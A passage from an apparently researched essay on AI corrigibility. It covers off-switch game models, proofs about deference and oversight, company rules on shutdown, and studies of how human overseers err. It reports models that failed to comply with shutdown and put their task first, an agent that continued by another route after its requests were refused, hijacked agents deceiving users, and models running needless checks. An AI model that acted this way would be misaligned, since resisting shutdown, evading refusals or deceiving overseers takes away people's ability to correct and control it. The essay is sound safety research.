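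These experiments all rely on labels and descriptions. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, instead gave models a partner's track record, which is closer to the lapse example. They built 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner or in the rules governing its performance, and calculated the best response to each history. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in both histories of every pair. The other six models did so in 81 to 97 per cent of pairs, and several reacted to the evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one case, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

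The same models also ran unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner's work, Sonnet 5 tested it in 29 and Gemini in 26. The models in this benchmark were supervising the partner, whereas the robot in an off-switch model is the one being supervised. A model that overreacts to failure will check a subordinate's work too often, and it may defer to an overseer too little for the same reason.

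## The case for deference that does not depend on the overseer's competence

An AI that decides how far to defer by estimating its overseer's competence can get the estimate wrong, and may then ignore the person who could have corrected it. Soares and colleagues wanted deference not to depend on that estimate. A corrigible machine accepts shutdown even when it believes, perhaps rightly, that the person pressing the switch is making a mistake.

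Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, condenses their aim into five requirements:

- The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or try to get someone else to.
- Any system it builds also respects shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can.

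Meeting all five at once is hard. A machine that gains by staying on has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and one that gains by shutting down has a reason to provoke them into pressing it.

### Turning off because the overseer wants it

In a post also called *Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017) gives a machine a reason to switch off that requires no estimate of the overseer's competence. He starts with an "act-based" agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences and does not work out for itself what would be best for her in the long run. Those preferences include knowing what the agent is doing, being able to correct it, and having it stop when she presses the off button. The agent therefore stops because she prefers it to, even if the press gives it no information about the value of its task.

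If the paper-clearing robot in the off-switch game is certain that a pile is rubbish, it could only lose by letting its owner switch it off. An act-based robot can be just as certain and still predict, correctly, that its owner wants it to stop. That prediction does not depend on how often she is wrong about papers.

Christiano thinks the prediction is easy because a machine does not need an accurate model of someone to know that she wants it to turn off when she presses the button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. Yudkowsky has objected that this only looks easy to humans. Christiano replies that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is simpler than inventing a deceptive plan, so a machine that can invent one should also be able to make that judgment. He also expects machines to get better at this prediction as they become more capable.

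Deference based on inferred values seems much more fragile to Christiano. If an agent's idea of the overseer's values differs slightly from what she would conclude on reflection, the agent and the overseer become adversaries. An agent that wants to be corrigible has a reason to reduce such errors, because even a rough idea of her preferences includes her wish for a more accurate one. For the same reason, it would build successors that share her preferences instead of its own. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that designers need to get close enough to corrigibility, and the system will then tend to move closer.

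Accidental presses are a harder case. If the owner brushes against the button while dusting, she may not want the robot to stop, and a robot trying to tell accidents from real presses would again be estimating her error rate. Christiano's argument works better if the preference that matters is about the switch in general. Most people would rather have a switch that always works than one where the robot reviews each press, even after they press it by accident.

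### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi builds deference into what the robot maximises. In the one-round version, the robot can act, wait for the human or switch itself off, as before, but it can also send her a message. Each of them may know things that the other doesn't. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The example weights below meet the theorem's conditions for task values between −1 and 1.

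| Score | How the robot earns or loses it | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 20 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the switch works | 12 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is | 8 |
| Task | The ordinary value of the outcome to the human | 1 |

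Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights in that order, B for the largest possible task value, and c for the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero (0.5 in the example). The theorem requires that the weights decrease down the list and that

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅
- α₄ > 2B·α₅/c

Under these conditions, an agent following any optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. It does the task as well as possible within those limits.

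To see where the human's mistakes enter, compare waiting with the better of the robot's two alternatives, keeping its message and its impact the same. Waiting raises the deference score by 2, so the robot's total incentive to wait is at least

2α₁ + α₅·Δ

where Δ is the incentive to defer from the original game. Her error rate affects only Δ. In the example the total is 40 + Δ, and since task values lie between −1 and 1, Δ can never fall below −2. The robot therefore waits for a human who decides by coin flip, and even for one who blocks every good action and allows every bad one. Nayebi notes that the result holds for any "p-rational" human, the type with a fixed lapse rate that Wängberg and colleagues defined.

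Her errors still reduce the value of the outcome. For the earlier robot with μ = σ = 1, always waiting loses 0.5 per decision compared with acting alone if she flips a coin, and 1 if she always presses the switch. (Clipping the tails of the bell curve to keep task values within a bound would change these figures slightly.)

The overseer can also approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, using an example in which the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. The robot waits, tells the truth, gets permission and does the harm. To guarantee that the robot does no harm on average, Nayebi adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt. The overseer must be vigilant, always pressing the switch when the action looks worse to her than shutdown, and shutdown itself must not be harmful on average. The guarantee holds however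 many good actions she blocks, but not if she approves an action that looks worse to her than shutdown.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than the one-round theorem. It requires the safety margins created by the weights to exceed

2·(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅)·γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is how much the robot values a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the conditions on the weights make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times α₄. It follows that γ must be below 0.1, so the theorem covers only robots that care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about the current one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights for more far-sighted robots, but that cannot meet this condition, because larger weights also increase the sum. The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies any error in the learned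 scores by a factor that passes a billion by the tenth round. A further promise, that the human benefits over many rounds, holds only if every permitted step has the highest possible value and the robot makes no errors at all.

The one-round theorem nevertheless clearly shows that a machine can defer without a favourable opinion of its overseer. In the February 2026 workshop version, Nayebi presents the framework as a guide to what developers should measure and says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Neither version includes an experiment.

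### Choosing when to ask

Nayebi's robot needs approval for everything it does, which would take a great deal of someone's time. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) try to reserve oversight for the steps that need it. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a small added controller chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask". The human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati give her no override when the AI plays because they want to isolate what would lead an AI to submit to oversight voluntarily.

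Their main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the human does not lose. This holds if the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own behaviour, and if the human does not benefit merely from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, in which case the theorem is true by definition.

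In the main version, the shared reward consists only of penalties: one for each unsafe action, one for asking and one for overseeing. If at least one pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, the pair that does so with the least oversight is stable: neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by changing only its own policy without risking an unsafe action. If each correction lowers the expected value of the task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

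The human's competence at the task affects ε but not whether the AI should ask. In one test, a robot learned an efficient route across a 10-by-12 grid, and the experimenters then placed lava on the route in three places. The overseer knew nothing about the goal and corrected the robot by choosing at random among the moves that avoided the lava. During training, unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the robot still reached the goal. By the end, both players intervened at 28 per cent of steps, down from about half.

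But this overseer never mistook lava for safe ground, and her competence at recognising danger does matter. Suppose the AI's proposal is unsafe with probability r, and that what happens after the human steps in is unsafe with probability e. The grid experiment used a penalty of 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Considering one step alone, playing costs 50r on average and asking costs 50e + 0.2, so the AI asks only if

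r > e + 0.004

As in the off-switch game, the AI therefore stops asking the human overseer if it thinks she is worse than it is at recognising danger. She cannot override an AI that acts without asking, so she cannot stop it once it has reached that conclusion.

Overman and Bayati also tested the design on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. After training, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, averaged over ten runs. A second language model played the human and oversaw at 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. Two models can evidently learn to coordinate oversight from a shared reward. However, whenever the AI asked and the human oversaw at a risky step, the violation was always prevented, so the experiment did not include an overseer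 who examined a dangerous action and allowed it.

### When the overseer does not heed the question

An overseer can also fail because she lacks information that the AI has. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds this to the Oversight Game. The human privately knows what she values, and the AI privately knows how good its proposal is. ("Contextual bandit" means that one round's action does not change the physical situation in the next.)

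In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the retrieval will probably topple the stack. The retrieval is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is faulty and 430 if it is sound. She cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30 per cent, so she values the retrieval at 49 on average and would approve it if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, and the robot expects no correction, so it retrieves the item without asking.

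The operator's mistake is to ignore what she could infer from being asked. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it every time, whatever she had believed beforehand. The robot is also unsure of her values, and puts the chance that she would want to stop a faulty retrieval rather than let it continue at one half. With the shared understanding, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent, and in the example it raises the average payoff by 96. Without the shared understanding, she intervenes only if she already puts the chance of a fault above 34 per cent. Tong calls the cases between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm.

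Repeated interaction can reduce the harm. The operator may learn from bad outcomes that the robot's proposals are risky. In this example, a single faulty retrieval always raises her estimate above 34 per cent, but the stack has probably fallen by then. Alternatively, the robot can ask a question even if it expects her to ignore it, so that she takes its next question seriously. Tong proves that always asking about faulty proposals is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop them is above 12 per cent divided by γ. The paper does not compare this policy with letting her learn from outcomes, and it reports no experiments.

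Here the AI stays silent because it expects a poor response, and Soares and colleagues wanted to remove this dependence on competence. Nayebi's robot would ask regardless, but because it asks about every action, the operator would learn nothing from the question alone. The robot would have to say in its message that the bracket is broken. It has reason to do so, because its scores lead it to choose the truthful, low-impact message with the best expected outcome, but the operator would still have to believe it.

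### What developers ask of their models

Two AI companies have written rules of this kind for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine people's ability to adjust, retrain or shut it down. Claude may disagree, propose alternatives, or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It may not express disagreement through deception, sabotage, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. Anthropic wants this priority not to depend on Claude's other values or on Claude doubting its own judgement.

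Anthropic wants an AI to defer to human overseers because people cannot yet verify the AI's motives and reasoning well enough to rely on its decision to resist. The company acknowledges that an AI that never resists will also fail to resist when resisting would be right, and it accepts this drawback.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and bars it from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as ends in themselves. The model can push back on a request that seems to be against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. OpenAI justifies its rules partly by the risk that a model may pursue the wrong objective because of faulty training or a misunderstanding. The ban on avoiding shutdown as an end in itself does not obviously cover a model that delays shutdown to finish its assigned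 task. The spec partly fills this gap by requiring that any agreed scope for autonomous work include a time at which the work must stop unless someone renews it.

Both companies allow a model to refuse an order to act, but Nayebi's ranking does not. A robot with Nayebi's scores carries out a harmful action if a careless overseer approves it, and loses points if it switches itself off instead. The companies' rules protect the off switch with a narrower form of deference, in which a model can refuse to do harm even if the overseer approves it, and still accept being stopped.

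### Harmful and foolish shutdowns

One objection is that a machine that always accepts shutdown will accept it even when shutdown does damage. Someone may turn off a system while it is steering a vehicle or controlling a chemical process. The off-switch game assumes that shutdown has a value of zero, which is wrong in such cases.

Designers can reduce the damage from foolish shutdowns by making shutdown safe. For a car, this might mean pulling over instead of cutting the engine in traffic. Carey and Everitt's condition that shutdown must not be harmful on average also requires this. If there is time, a machine can also warn the person before it complies, which would probably prevent many foolish shutdowns.

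Some losses would remain, and the case for accepting them depends on how often the machine is wrong when it is confident. In the earlier example with an overseer who lapses 20 per cent of the time, unconditional waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a 15 per cent chance that the robot has badly misjudged the action. That error rate would be high for a well-tested machine doing a familiar job, but it is much more plausible for a new system whose reasoning nobody can check. The argument is therefore strongest for AI systems whose values developers cannot yet verify, which is the situation Anthropic describes.

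### Who counts as the overseer

If a machine obeys anyone who presses its off switch, its safety depends on who can press it. A thief could turn off a security system, and two legitimate users could give opposite orders. The overseer's identity matters more when the machine defers regardless of her competence, because the machine no longer has a reason of its own to doubt a bad order.

Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's overseers disagree about safety. It bases this on its current legal responsibility for Claude and does not claim special wisdom. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not deceive people or resist shutdown. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, putting its own basic rules first, then developers' instructions,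 then users'.

These rules require the model to establish who is giving an order. In the experiments by Biyani and colleagues, some models complied with shutdown orders much less often when they could not verify them. Some of that may have been reasonable caution, in which case better authentication would be part of the solution.

Authentication cannot settle who should have the authority. A commenter on Christiano's post describes a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. Either party could escape the agreement if it could correct the AI. A reply suggests making the AI answer to a judiciary, but notes that someone would have to construct the judiciary, which would raise the same questions.

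### Whether training can instil the priority

Developers train today's models on examples and feedback, and cannot write deference into them as the largest of five weights. Nayebi proves that a robot that learns its scores has at most a C·(ε₁ + 4ε₂) chance of failing in a single round, where ε₁ is how far the robot falls short of the best policy, ε₂ is the largest error in the learned total score, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the example weights, C is 0.7. If the robot plans perfectly and its total score is never wrong by more than 0.01, its chance of failing in a round is at most 2.8 per cent.

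This condition is demanding because it applies to the worst error in any situation. The paper's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given average error, which would not be enough. Suppose the learned score is perfect in all but one situation in 10,000, where it is wrong by 40, enough to cancel the reward for waiting. The average error is only 0.004, but the theorem guarantees nothing. Real shutdown orders are rare, so they could easily be among the situations that training covers badly.

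Testing cannot fully remove this doubt. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible AI system and environment, whether the system will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible because no program can determine whether every other program eventually finishes. Developers can check a system's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but they cannot be sure from this how it will behave later.

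Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how well learned corrigibility would survive an increase in capability. Yudkowsky worries that a system could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons rather than be a separate principle for it to re-examine. But he concedes that learned corrigibility, like anything else a model learns, can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it cannot by itself protect against such failures. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave and train it on them.

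The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues suggest that training has instilled the priority more strongly in some models than in others. Some of the models that failed to stop produced explanations that put the task first, which reverses the ranking Nayebi proposes.

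## Random errors and systematic biases in shutdown decisions

How well each of the three designs works depends partly on whether the overseer's errors are random or systematic. A machine that learns from her decisions can come to recognise random errors, but it may mistake a systematic bias for a preference. A machine that accepts every shutdown does not need to distinguish between the two, but the kind of error still affects how much value it gives up.

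### A human with a shifted cut-off

In the simplest model of bias, the human is consistent. She knows U and allows the action whenever U is above a cut-off b. A rational human has a cut-off of 0. A nervous one has a positive cut-off and blocks actions that would do a little good, while a complacent one has a negative cut-off and allows actions that do a little harm.

For the earlier robot with μ = σ = 1, the average slope of her decision rule is the height of the robot's bell curve at b, and the probability that she presses the switch is the area to the left of b. The formula for a bell-shaped belief then gives

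Δ = φ(b − 1) − Φ(b − 1)

These figures follow from this formula and do not come from a published paper. The incentive to defer is 0.083 at b = 0. It falls slowly at first, to 0.075 at b = 0.25, because at that point she blocks only good actions worth less than 0.25. It reaches zero near b = 0.70 and is about −0.10 at b = 1.

At b = 0.70, the biased human decides wrongly in 22 per cent of cases. The same robot stops deferring to a human who lapses 7.1 per cent of the time, and to one with noisy perception who errs about 16 per cent of the time. It tolerates more errors from the biased human because her errors are small, losing at most 0.70 each and 0.37 on average.

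### Pressing too slowly and too quickly

The direction of the bias matters as much as its size, and its effect depends on what the robot would have done alone. If the robot would otherwise have acted at once, waiting changes the outcome only when the human presses the switch. A human who is reluctant to press does so only when the action's utility U is well below zero, so each press prevents a loss. Waiting for her is therefore never worse than acting at once, whatever the robot believes and however reluctant she is.

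If a robot would otherwise have dropped its plan, asking a human overseer changes the outcome only when she lets the plan go ahead. An overseer who is slow to press the off switch allows some harmful actions, so asking her can lead to damage that the robot would have avoided by shutting down. One who is quick to press it allows only clearly good actions. Asking her about a doubtful plan is therefore safe, but she also blocks useful actions that a confident robot would have taken.

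| Cut-off b | Δ if the robot would otherwise act (μ = 1) | Δ if it would otherwise shut down (μ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

If the overseer approves everything, Δ is zero for a robot that would have acted anyway, so any penalty for asking stops it from asking. At b = −1, the earlier penalty of 0.04 is already enough to stop it from asking.

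Effort is one likely cause of a negative cut-off. If stopping the robot takes effort that the robot leaves out of U, the overseer will stop it only when the harm outweighs that effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct mistakes labelled as coming from an AI system when the correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI.

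### What averaging can and cannot remove

A robot can reduce the effect of random errors by consulting several reviewers. Suppose each reviewer scores the action as U plus a random error with standard deviation 1.5, above the 0.88 at which the robot with μ = σ = 1 stops deferring to one human with noisy perception. If three reviewers make independent errors, the average of their scores has an error with standard deviation 1.5/√3, or 0.87, so the robot gains slightly by waiting for them. Majority voting can also make deferring worthwhile. The robot loses by waiting for one human who lapses 10 per cent of the time, but a majority of three such people, lapsing independently, is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, which raises the incentive to defer from −0.03 to 0.05.

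Averaging does not remove errors that the reviewers share. If each reviewer's error has standard deviation t, and a fraction ρ of its variance is common to all of them, the average of n scores has an error of

t·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation t of 1.5 and half the variance is shared, the standard deviation of their average error stays above 1.06 however many reviewers the robot consults, so the robot never gains by waiting for their decision. Three people who all use a cut-off of 1 always vote the same way, so consulting all three instead of one leaves Δ, the robot's gain from waiting, at −0.10.

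Asking the same person twice helps only with errors that change from one occasion to the next, and she may repeat her first answer. A second person has different biases, but both may make the same mistake if they had the same training or are looking at the same misleading display.

The robot can correct for a bias it knows about. If a reviewer scores every action 1 too low, the robot can add 1 to her scores, which makes them as useful as an unbiased reviewer's. A press of the off switch carries less information than a score. If she presses it whenever an action is worth less than 1, the actions she presses it for are still worth 0.20 on average, so without other information the robot does best by ignoring her. It would do better to ask her for more information, perhaps a score.

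A robot that doesn't know a person's bias b can't tell how much to correct for it. For a single decision, an unknown bias has the same effect as noise, so if the robot thinks b follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t, it also stops deferring when t reaches 0.88. But asking the same person again doesn't remove the bias, and the robot loses value if it corrects for a bias she doesn't have. If her cut-off is 0, the actions she stops are worth −0.53 on average, so a robot that overrides her because it thinks her cut-off is 1 loses an average of 0.53 each time. If the robot knows that b is either 0 or 1, it should defer unless it thinks the chance of 1 is above 45 per cent. To find out which is true, it needs evidence about U other than her decisions.

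### Presses that do not track the action's value

All of these people are at least more likely to allow a good action than a bad one. If a supervisor switches the robot off in 10 per cent of cases for reasons that have nothing to do with U, the robot with μ = σ = 1 loses 0.10 on average by waiting for her, as it would with lightning. (U is the action's full value to her compared with shutdown. A supervisor who presses because she wants some quiet is therefore responding to U, even if the robot is doing its job well.)

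Wängberg and colleagues also consider an "anti-rational" human, who blocks every good action and allows every bad one. Waiting for her is worth −0.083 to the same robot, compared with 1 for acting at once. Her decisions are as informative as a rational person's, since the robot would get 1.083 if it could do the opposite of whatever she chose. But in the off-switch game, a robot that waits has to accept her decision, so it has no reason to wait.

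Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U, the action's value to the human, follows a bell curve. The formula averages the link between the human's decisions and U over the possible values of U, weighting each value by how likely the robot thinks it is, so rare values have little effect. A robot may therefore have good reason to defer to someone who judges everyday actions well but would approve a catastrophic one.

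### Approval fatigue

Researchers often describe an overseer's errors with signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to people monitoring AI systems. The theory uses two measures, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines them for an overseer who can reject an AI's work. Sensitivity, d′, is how well she distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects it. If H is the share of bad actions she stops and F the share of good ones she stops, then

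d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½·[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Noise lowers d′, and a shifted cut-off changes c. To find out whether she takes more care when more is at stake, researchers also have to vary the stakes.

The closest everyday equivalent of the off-switch game is the approval prompt, in which an AI agent asks before it acts and the user allows or refuses the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of such prompts in Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the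 command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Noise alone cannot explain this result, because a coin flip would have stopped half of the dangerous commands. The testers either had a cut-off far below zero or had stopped reading the commands. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often tired testers refused safe commands, which Anthropic does not report.

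In ordinary use, people refuse 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Users may reject a plan because they want to improve it, but the difference suggests that people think more about a whole plan than about a single command, and so that the scrutiny a machine receives depends partly on how it requests approval.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how useful such an overseer is. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so users wrongly refuse at most about 3 per cent of those. If they also catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, then under the corrected rule from Wängberg and colleagues' model, waiting is better than acting when the expected harm is more than 22 per cent of the expected benefit. The paper-clearing robot, for which this ratio is 67 per cent, would wait, while the robot with μ = σ = 1, for which it is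 7.7 per cent, would act. If people catch only 5 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in a session, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The estimate combines data from two groups of people and assumes that every wrong refusal loses the whole benefit, although an agent can often ask again.

On the same figures, a refusal multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by about 4.5, while an approval divides them by only about 1.1. A machine that assumed ordinary noise would greatly overestimate how strongly an approval indicates safety. The earlier rule, that presses are never mistaken but approvals may be, is closer to how these people behave.

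In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action, the default for most subscribers, and it used the test to justify the change. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test. The change resembles a machine that stops asking an unreliable overseer, except that the classifier replaces her and the agent doesn't rely on its own judgement. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode ones. Users had chosen their own mode, however, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

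In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66, so they could tell the two apart fairly well, and their errors came mostly from a cut-off shifted towards approval.

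The participants also showed signs of insensitivity to stakes. Twelve of the 34 allowed the assistant to buy $12 of travel insurance, and the same number let it permanently delete an old work document or read private messages. They did distinguish the extremes, since 30 allowed a call to the airport and only seven allowed a public post about the trip. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a user can welcome help she did not request.

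Asking people to review fewer actions did not make them more careful in Yan's study. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones, and stopped 53.9 per cent of those seven. However, a session of 18 actions may be too short to cause much fatigue.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on each action individually. Requiring the robot to ask therefore gives little protection if the person usually says yes.

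*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned off approval to avoid hundreds of prompts, which is equivalent to setting the cut-off so low that every action passes. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, approving a setup script looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. Someone reading such a prompt gets a very noisy signal of U, and a second reviewer reading the same words would do no better.

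Refusing an agent's request can be less effective than switching it off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued by another route. The paper also suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a machine should be slow to treat them as a sign of growing trust.

### Automation bias

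People also make mistakes because a machine has suggested them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

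These errors don't look like random noise, because they occur where the machine is wrong. An overseer who adopts the robot's mistakes may have a good overall record and still be of little use when the robot is wrong. Majority voting makes the problem worse. If three inexperienced readers each had a 19.8 per cent chance of rating a scan correctly after seeing the same wrong suggestion, and decided separately, the majority would be right only about 10 per cent of the time.

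A better remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer, so that their errors are less likely to match the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. For an off switch, the overseer could judge the situation before seeing the robot's proposal, although that would take more of her time.

A milder form of influence shifts the cut-off, or criterion, for a judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had simulated AI help that was right 70 per cent of the time. Without help, participants were cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.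 People who knew more about the task had greater sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

This is a clear example of a shifted cut-off, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed. The shift isn't necessarily harmful, because the participants had been reluctant to say that a theme was present and the recommendations moved them towards a neutral criterion. A similar push towards agreeing with the machine would worsen the decisions of an overseer who already presses the switch too rarely.

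More information about what an agent is doing does not always make people better at checking it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A robot that took their greater confidence as a sign of greater reliability would therefore be wrong.

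Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks for their field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. When experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

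### Alarm and deception

Good measurements of people stopping a machine too readily are harder to find. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, surveyed in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, about 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of the cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong.

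The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This may not show widespread distrust, because the figure probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and kept it. It is a share of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, roughly the number of easier trials in which they received any AI advice.

In 1988 the alarmed crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The case shows that a frightened person can make an error with enormous stakes, contrary to the Boltzmann model, in which such errors are the rarest. One case cannot show how often fear leads people to overrule machines.

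Frequent false alarms can make overseers less cautious. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they often lead people to stop using an automated aid, and someone who ignores her monitoring system will probably press the switch too rarely. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people attach less blame to harmful inaction than to harmful action, so an overseer may be slower to stop a machine that continues unless she intervenes than to withhold approval from one that waits for her.

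Someone can also deliberately cause an overseer to make errors. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6 per cent of 303 participants noticed that a compromised AI agent was deceiving them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites evidence that supervising an agent helps people avoid manipulative interfaces, but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

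Li and colleagues studied agents that an attacker had hijacked, not an AI that persuades its overseer to leave it running. Either kind of deception could produce the worst pattern in the off-switch game, where the overseer approves harmful actions more readily than harmless ones. This may happen if the deceiver chooses which harmful actions look safe.

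## Whether a machine can tell a human mistake from a human preference

A robot can correct for a person's bias only if it knows that the pattern in her decisions is one. Suppose a supervisor switches off a warehouse robot every evening, an hour before its shift ends. She may be overcautious when she is tired, in which case the robot would serve her better by carrying on. Or she may value something that the robot leaves out of U, such as an hour of quiet for her paperwork. A robot that overrides people for their own good has to tell these cases apart, and it can't do so from their behavior alone.

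### One press, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine cannot tell a person's mistakes from her preferences from her behaviour alone. They split the person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which contains all her skill and biases and turns those wants into behaviour. Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

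Take the paper-clearing robot. Its owner presses the switch whenever it starts on a pile in the study, and lets it clear the piles in the hall. At least four explanations fit:

| How she chooses | What she values | What the robot should do in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she picks the better option | The study papers matter and the hall papers are rubbish | Leave the papers alone |
| Anti-rationally: she picks the worse option | The study papers are rubbish and the hall papers matter | Throw them out |
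| By reflex: she presses in the study whatever she wants | Nothing | It makes no difference |
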